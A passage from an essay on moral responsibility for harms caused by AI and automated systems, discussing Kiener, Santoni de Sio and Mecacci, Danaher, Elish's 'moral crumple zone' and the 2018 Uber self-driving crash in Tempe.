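A low accident rate would not satisfy Sparrow either, because the relatives of someone who was killed would still have nobody to explain the death. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that, on the contrary, they would have too many people to ask. He defines responsibility as answerability, meaning that others may reasonably ask a person to explain and justify her conduct. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if

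1. she caused it or contributed to it, and
2. she had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

A person can owe an answer for a harm without being at fault. Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. People would rightly be appalled if the driver said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not stop. He can escape blame by showing that he took care, whereas taking care makes no difference under strict liability.

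Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who ought to have taken his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or make it up to them some other way. Similarly, the driver can't undo the death, so he should do the next best thing. (On this view, the debtor's old reason explains why she ought to repay what she can.)

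AI puts more people in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designed software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks Carol, Dan and any testers, regulators or others who contributed must all answer for it.

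He admits that this creates a practical problem, since it may be impossible to call everyone to account, and picking only a few would be arbitrary. One solution is for someone suitable to take responsibility voluntarily. Because she was already answerable, accepting her offer does her no injustice.

Kiener gives a good account of what victims' families are owed, but his conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them is little evidence of control. A data labeller who drew boxes around pedestrians may have contributed to a crash on another continent, and she had an obligation to label carefully. She seems answerable for the crash by Kiener's test, although she could tell the family almost nothing about it.

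He also suggests that a fair system of answering might leave no need for blame, except where it uncovered a fault. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people have less incentive to prevent wrong behaviour if they can regularly avoid blame for it. A system of answering would therefore have to look hard for faults as well as collect apologies.

### Four separate gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that writers on the responsibility gap have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four:

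| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented an avoidable car crash |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor can't tell her patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to the public | A private contractor won't say why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits |
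| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duties, or the ability and will to meet them | A manager sincerely believes that harm from her company's product is not her concern |

They trace these gaps to several causes, only some of which involve machine learning. Large bureaucracies spread decisions over so many people that nobody deserves blame for the result. In public administration, much of the discretion that officials once used face to face has passed to programmers and data analysts, whom the public seldom sees.

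The incoherence argument is only about blame, so these distinctions limit what it could show even if it worked. Weizman's visa officer could not say what had triggered the security flag and had no means to check it, so accountability and control were both missing. Weizman would have had a complaint even if nobody had been negligent.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope to deal with all four gaps by designing institutions as well as software for meaningful human control, using the conditions of tracking and tracing. Institutional design matters in the contractor's case because better software won't help a claimant if the contractor is allowed to keep its workings secret.

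### Giving up control on purpose

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option involves serious moral loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may face such a choice. She can tell herself that there was a right answer, pass the decision to someone else, or accept the burden of making it. A colleague who took over the decision would also take on the burden, but a machine would not feel it, so delegating some of these choices to machines could spare people a great deal of distress.

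This argument is most persuasive when the reasons don't settle the choice. But a coin toss would also spare the doctor from choosing, and everyone understands how a coin works. A machine is better than a coin only if it first rules out the options that the medical facts exclude, and someone has to be responsible for whether it does that well. The hospital can relieve the doctor of choosing between two patients, but it is still responsible for how that choice is made.

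Gong proposed in 2025 that responsibility should go to those who knowingly gave up control in return for a benefit. The rule is attractive because it stops people who profit from a machine's independence from using that independence as an excuse. It would apply to a company that replaces its drivers with software to save wages.

On its own, though, the rule would hold too many people responsible. A passenger in a self-driving taxi also knowingly gives up control for a benefit, but she has no say in how the company tests its cars, and it would be strange to hold her responsible for a crash. The rule would also let a company escape responsibility by choosing not to find out how much control it has given up. It seems the rule should also require that the person had some say over how others would use the system, and should count deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

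### How far back blame can go

Vargas objects that people often can't foresee where an earlier choice will lead. The objection also applies to enablers, because blaming them for a crash means tracing it back to a choice they made earlier.

Whether blame for a harm can be traced to an engineer depends almost entirely on how the harm is described. Any engineer can foresee that something might go wrong with her software, but not that it will kill a particular person on a particular evening. If tracing requires that the exact event was foreseeable, nobody who builds a learning system will ever be to blame for what it does, but if it is enough to foresee that something might go wrong, every builder will be to blame for everything the system does.

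A reasonable middle course is to ask whether a careful person would have known from the foreseeable description what to do differently. An engineer who knows that people sometimes cross roads away from crossings can prepare her software for that. If she knows only that something might go wrong, she can take only general precautions, such as testing the car and keeping its brakes working. She may be to blame if she omits those precautions, but not for every failure that happens despite them.

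On this test, some harms from AI will trace back to nobody, because the first developers to meet a new kind of failure may have had no warning of what to avoid. Such harms should become less common as people learn how a kind of system fails, but new kinds of system will bring new ones.

### The moral crumple zone

People who can't find a distant culprit may blame someone nearby instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator who had only limited control over the technology absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

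One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but this meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions were the major factor in making the accident serious, but also faulted their training and the design of the control room.

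Elish's idea explains how too much blame can fall in one place and too little in another. It doesn't imply that the operator is always innocent.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

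The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path properly. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent unnecessary braking, so the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away.

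Nobody could have used that alarm to prevent the crash. But Vasquez had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and she didn't need to wait for an alarm. At 43 miles per hour, or about 19.2 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

19.2 × 1.5 + 19.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 55 metres

to stop. The car was about 108 metres away when its sensors detected Herzberg. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. They found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show and that she had repeatedly looked down. Her lawyers said that she had only been listening to the show, and had been looking at work messages.

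The Safety Board found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. It listed Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

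In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's definition perfectly. By Fischer's test, she had guidance control over whether the car hit Herzberg, because she could have looked up and braked. But her employer had given her a job that people do badly, because their attention drifts when they watch a machine that hardly ever fails. The same thing happened to the Anthropic testers who caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Uber's managers could have known that a driver alone in a car for hours might stop watching, even without foreseeing this particular crash.

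So it is hard to find a responsibility gap in Tempe. The driver and Uber both had duties that they failed to meet, and investigators identified most of the failures. Control was missing, and three of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's four remedies were available. Uber could have kept a second person in the car and checked that the drivers were watching. Arizona could have required a safety plan before it let Uber test on public roads. Uber could also have kept a safety barrier that came with the car, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Prosecutors never charged anyone for switching it off.
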